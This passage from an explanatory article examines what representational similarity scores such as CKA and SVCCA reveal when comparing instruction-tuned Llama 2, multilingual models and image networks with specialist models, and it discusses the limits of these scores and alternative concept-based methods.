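| 10–15 | High for all the specialists | "Transition" layers, where representations become specific to the task |
| 16–32 | Still high, but somewhat less so | "Refinement" layers, which prepare the answer |

Two further measurements fit this division. From the transition layers onwards, it took more directions to account for 99 per cent of the variance in the tuned model than in the original Llama 2, and the tuned model's vectors formed clearer clusters by task. However, the researchers could not identify any transition layers on a set of tasks they had kept out of training.

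### Opposite interpretations of low scores

Zhao and colleagues took low similarity as a sign of poorly encoded tasks in the original Llama 2, but of more general representations in the tuned model's layers 1 to 9. The opposite could be true in each case. The original Llama 2 may already have been able to translate using general representations, and the tuned model's early layers may have lost information about individual tasks. Knowing how well the original Llama 2 translates would help settle the first question, but Zhao and colleagues report results on individual tasks only for the tuned model and the specialists.

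The specialists' starting point also changes what the score measures. In the BERT experiment, the general model's training data included all of the specialist's. Each Llama 2 specialist is the original Llama 2 with additional training on one task, so its training data includes all of the original's. Its similarity to the original therefore measures how far the additional training moved the vectors.

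Training may change the vectors a lot because the model stored little information about translation, or because the prompt did not lead it to translate before training. The vectors come from just before the answer, so a model about to write French may have a very different vector there from a model about to continue in English, even if both store the same information about French.

High similarity to a specialist is also ambiguous if the specialist learned little. Zhao and colleagues concluded from high scores that Llama 2 already encoded sentiment analysis well, but the specialist for Sentiment140, one of the sentiment datasets, was right only 44.5 per cent of the time. Similarity to that specialist is therefore weak evidence that Llama 2 encoded the task well.

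The low scores in layers 1 to 9 may partly reflect the amount of training. The tuned model trained for up to 100,000 steps with 64 examples per step, and the specialists for up to 10,000 steps with 16 examples per step. At these limits, the tuned model would have processed 40 times as many examples as a specialist, although training could stop early. Training a specialist for as long as the tuned model would show whether the difference comes from the variety of tasks or only from longer training.

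Performance better supports the high similarity scores in the later layers. The specialist did better than the tuned model in 49 of the study's 60 results on tasks in the training mixture, but its lead was less than five points in 44 of those. The clearest exception is CB, a test of whether one text follows from another, on which the tuned model scored 49.6 per cent and the specialist 83.2 per cent. Zhao and colleagues describe the tuned model's representations in layers 10 to 15 as almost identical to those of the specialists, so almost identical representations apparently did not guarantee equal performance. However, they show similarity for groups of tasks, and CB's similarity score may have been lower than the rest of its group's.

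The instruction wording could also have raised the scores, because the researchers used ten templates for each task. If the last token's vector depends mainly on the template, inputs that share a template will have similar vectors in both models, regardless of what information about the task each model stores. Computing CKA separately for each template would test this.

### Similarity and reading difficulty

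Zhao and colleagues also tried to explain why the tuned model resembled some specialists more than others. They used reading difficulty as a rough measure of specialised vocabulary and correlated it with similarity across the tasks. In Zhao's thesis, the correlation is about 0.4 in most layers from layer 15 onwards, for both difficulty formulas they tried. In the same layers of the original Llama 2, it never exceeds 0.16. They concluded that instruction tuning makes a model encode more information for tasks with more specialised vocabulary.

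This result agrees with the BERT experiment, in which book-specific words had higher similarity than general words. But a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation between tasks. With 60 independent tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.59, and the real uncertainty is greater because many of the tasks are closely related. Reading difficulty also depends on sentence length, so the correlation may reflect differences in length, such as those between news articles and short messages, rather than specialised vocabulary.

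The researchers reported "no clear correlation" between similarity and the number of inputs used to compute it, but the correlation reaches 0.43 in layer 6 of the tuned model, as high as the correlations with reading difficulty. From layer 15 onwards it is slightly negative, so sample size is unlikely to explain the result for reading difficulty. But sample size may have affected the scores in the early layers, and the claim about shared representations depends on those scores.

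### Thirty-three languages

The multilingual study first appeared as *A Joint Matrix Factorization Analysis of Multilingual Representations* (2023) and is also a chapter of Zhao's thesis. The researchers trained one model on Wikipedia text in 33 languages, with about 30 million tokens for each, and a separate model for each language. They compared the multilingual model with all 33 single-language models in one calculation.

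For language $\ell$, let $Y_\ell$ be the general model's vectors and $Z_\ell$ the specialist's vectors for the same words. The product $\Omega_\ell = Z_\ell^\top Y_\ell$ is a table of how each column of one matrix varies with each column of the other. A method called PARAFAC2 approximates all 33 tables together:

$$\Omega_\ell \approx U_\ell\,\Sigma_\ell\,V^\top$$

The matrix $V$ contains a set of directions in the general model. $U_\ell$ connects these directions to the specialist for language $\ell$, and the diagonal of $\Sigma_\ell$, which the researchers call the language's *signature*, gives the strength of each connection. The researchers can compare signatures because $V$ is the same for every language. They treat a high average of the values in a signature as a sign that the general model represents the language well. These averages are less comparable between models than SVCCA scores,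 because the numbers in $\Omega_\ell$ grow with the size of the vectors unless the researcher rescales them.

Chinese and Japanese had weaker signatures than the other languages. The researchers suspected the writing systems, so they converted the Chinese and Japanese text to the Latin alphabet and retrained the models. The signatures of the two languages were then much closer to the rest in every layer above the embedding layer. This was a good use of a low score because it helped the researchers find a possible cause they could test by changing the training data. The result does not show that the original model was any worse at Chinese.

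In another experiment, the researchers cut one language's training text to a tenth. The signatures for English and French hardly changed, but those for Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese, which had no close relatives in the mixture, fell from about 0.3 to nearly 0 above the embedding layer. The researchers concluded that a language with little text is hard to represent robustly without help from related languages. These low scores mean that the model failed to learn, unlike the low scores in layers 1 to 9 of the tuned Llama 2, which meant that that model had generalised.

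The specialists in this experiment also trained on only a tenth of the text, so a poor Korean specialist might partly explain the low score. The lack of text is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the English and French specialists had just as little. Researchers could separate the causes by comparing the general model with a Korean specialist trained on the full text, and measuring how well each predicts new Korean sentences.

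The researchers also tried sampling the language with little text more often. They chose each language with probability proportional to its amount of text raised to the power 0.3, so a language with a tenth as much text as the others was chosen half as often ($0.1^{0.3} \approx 0.5$) instead of a tenth as often. This improved the signatures only slightly, so repeating the same sentences more often was apparently not enough.

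The researchers correlated the last layer's average signatures with published results on nine multilingual tasks. The table shows the correlations for XLM-R, a public model with the same design as theirs. The last column gives the correlation needed for significance at the 5 per cent level, given the number of languages.

| Task | Languages | Correlation | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 22 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
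| Finding names in text | 22 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Matching translated sentences (Tatoeba) | 21 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 12 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Answering questions (XQuAD) | 10 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 7 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Answering questions (MLQA) | 7 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Answering questions (TyDiQA) | 6 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Matching translated sentences (BUCC) | 4 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

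The highest correlation in the table, 0.83, comes from only four languages and could easily be due to chance. The two results with 22 languages are stronger evidence that signatures are related to performance. Stricter scoring of the answers lowers the XQuAD correlation to 0.45, which is not significant. Even the stronger correlations may reflect a common cause, such as how closely a language resembles the others in the mixture.

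### The same outputs from different representations

These studies assume that differences in representation correspond to differences in what models do. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, tested this assumption mathematically for linear networks with two layers of weights. Such a network turns an input $x$ into a hidden vector $W_1x$ and then into an output $W_2W_1x$. If we replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, the hidden vector becomes $QW_1x$, but the output stays the same because $Q^{-1}Q$ cancels.

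CCA ignores changes of this kind. But a hidden layer can also carry information that never reaches the output, and this affects every score discussed so far. Suppose two networks represent the features $g$ and $s$ with variance 1 each and use them in the same way. The second network has another unit, unrelated to either feature, with a variance of 100 and an outgoing weight of zero. The two networks give identical outputs for every input, but

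$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1 + 1}{\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\ \sqrt{1^2+1^2+100^2}} \approx 0.014$$

Linear regression does not solve the problem, because the first network's columns explain only 2/102, or about 2 per cent, of the second network's variance. If the second network were the specialist, the general model would seem to lack nearly everything the specialist has, although it lacks only something the specialist never uses. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between information a system carries and information it uses.

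Braun and colleagues showed how much a nonlinear network's hidden activations can vary while its classifications stay the same. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its hidden activations for 1,024 training images until the activations, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

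Two networks can also have matching representations at one layer but behave differently. If their hidden vectors at that layer are the same but their outgoing weights differ, every similarity score for the layer will be perfect, even though the networks may give different answers.

In ordinary training, networks do not usually arrive at elephants. Braun and colleagues looked for pressures that might explain this. Neither good performance on new data nor resistance to noise in the inputs was enough to determine the representations. Resistance to noise in the *weights* was. With $n$ training examples, hidden vectors $H$ and suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is

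$$\frac{1}{2n}\left(\lVert H\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2 + c\right)$$

where $c$ does not depend on the choice of solution. Large hidden vectors are costly because they magnify any error in the next layer's weights. In the example, an error in the unused unit's outgoing weight would disturb the output with 100 times as much variance as the same error in the weight for $g$.

All the linear networks that best resist weight noise have the same table of similarities between inputs, which is determined by the training data. Networks with the smallest possible sum of squared weights also share a single table, but it generally differs from the first one. Similarity can therefore reflect function when two networks solve the task under the same constraint. These proofs do not cover language models, although Braun and colleagues also found that adding unused units or rescaling units made the performance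 of nonlinear networks trained on digits more sensitive to weight noise.

### Several ways to represent a difficult feature

Two models can represent a difficult feature in incompatible ways even when both use every part of their representations. Lampinen and colleagues give this as one reason the hard question in their experiments took up much less of the representation than the easy one. Another is that networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned early tend to take up more of the representation. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. According to *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, a feature's position in the output sequence also affects how strongly a network represents it.

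Their example of a difficult feature is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Here are two ways a network with two hidden units can represent it.

| Inputs that are on | Answer | Network 1: "only the first", "only the second" | Network 2: "at least one", "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only the first | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Only the second | Yes | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
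| Both | No | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Network 1 gets the answer by adding its two units, and Network 2 by subtracting its second unit from its first. Both are always right, but their CKA is only 0.2 if the four cases are equally common. Network 1 has the same representation for "neither" and "both", and Network 2 has the same representation whichever single input is on, so no map can fully turn either network's representation into the other's. The answer accounts for a third of the variance in each network.

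Lampinen and colleagues trained five networks on each of several combinations of questions. Networks trained on several hard questions resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy questions about the same inputs, even though the networks trained on easy questions could not answer the hard ones. A general model could therefore reach the ceiling, the average similarity between specialists, with only the easy features. Wide differences between specialists are not necessarily noise, because they may include information that all the specialists need but represent differently.

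### Similar scores from different clues

Models that rely on different features can score as similar if those features usually occur together. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) cites Bowers and colleagues, who argue that an artificial network can score as similar to a brain while using different features. It also cites Dujmović and colleagues, who found that representational similarity analysis is not robust when the inputs change.

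Two models that represent different clues can have a high CKA score if the clues usually occur together in the test data. Suppose one model recognises fiction by the word "novel" and another by characters' names. Each clue appears in half of the test reviews, and in 95 per cent of the reviews the clues are either both present or both absent. The correlation between them is then $2 \times 0.95 - 1 = 0.90$. If each model represents only its own clue, their CKA is the square of this, 0.81. If the clues were uncorrelated in the test reviews, it would be 0.

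A high score on ordinary book reviews therefore doesn't show that the general model recognises fiction the way the specialist does. Researchers could separate the clues by editing reviews, for instance replacing "novel" with "book" and keeping the names. They would also need to check whether each model's predictions changed, because the clue with the most variance may not be the one the model uses.

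### What similarity scores are still good for

Similarity scores are still useful despite these results. Harvey and colleagues proved that CKA measures how closely the best readouts from two models agree, averaged over many possible targets. Similarity also reflects function under the constraints that Braun and colleagues identified. Choosing which score to use is still difficult. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey, notes that different measures often disagree. It describes a benchmark that tests whether a measure responds to changes that affect a network's behaviour and ignores changes that do not. CCA and CKA each failed one of these two tests.

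Similarity scores also make it possible to find where models differ with little extra work. Once they had the specialists, Zhao and colleagues could compare more than 60 tasks across 32 layers, which gives over 1,900 scores, without training any probes. In his thesis, Zhao suggests using the results to plan interventions. One such intervention would replace the vectors in layers 10 to 15 during one task with vectors from another task. If the model then began to perform the second task, this would be much stronger evidence for the role of those layers than their similarity to the specialists.

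### Finding out what differs

Researchers can also break an overall score into parts. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) compared an image network with human judgements of which objects are alike, and found an overall correlation of 0.55. The correlation was as high as 0.80 for a few dimensions and declined gradually across the others. It took 40 dimensions to account for 95 per cent of the variance in similarity, so the overall result did not come from just a handful of well-matched dimensions.

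Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, go further and identify what one image model represents and another does not. Their method has four steps:

1. *Find each model's concepts.* A concept is a pattern of activity that several pieces of images produce, such as pieces that show a bird's tail. The researchers extract ten for each class of object.
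2. *Predict one model's concepts from the other model's activations,* using linear regression. If the predicted strength of a concept correlates poorly with its actual strength, the other model does not represent that concept well.
3. *Look at the largest errors.* Images for which the prediction is much too high or too low show what the two models treat differently.
4. *Replace the actual strengths with the predicted ones* and see whether the model's answers change.

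To test the method, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two networks on photographs of birds, some of which they had marked with a pink square. For the first network, the square appeared on 70 per cent of the pictures of common eiders, a kind of duck, and so helped to identify them. For the second, it appeared on half the pictures of every species and so did not help to identify any of them. Both networks were about 34 per cent accurate. The second network's similarity to the first was almost 0 for the concept of the pink square, but high for two other concepts. An average over all the concepts could have hidden the one difference the researchers had deliberately introduced.

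The researchers also compared ordinary networks, one of which had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. When they predicted this concept from another network, the prediction was too high for pictures of weights and gym equipment and too low for pictures of people. In the replacement step, concepts that were poorly predicted, and so had low similarity, changed the network's output only if they were important to its decisions.

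Kondapaneni and colleagues tested only image models, but they see no obstacle to using the method on language models. For book reviews, the researcher would extract concepts from the specialist and try to predict them from the general model. Suppose the prediction failed for a concept that responds to publishers' names. If replacing the concept's strengths made the specialist worse at predicting hidden words, the general model would lack a usable form of a concept the specialist relies on. If the specialist's predictions of hidden words stayed the same, the missing concept could lower the similarity score without mattering for that task.

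The method can still miss weakly represented features. Ten concepts can't reproduce all of a layer's activity, and the extraction favours patterns that account for most of it. The regression also penalises large weights, so a concept that the general model represents weakly may seem to be missing unless the researcher first rescales the columns.
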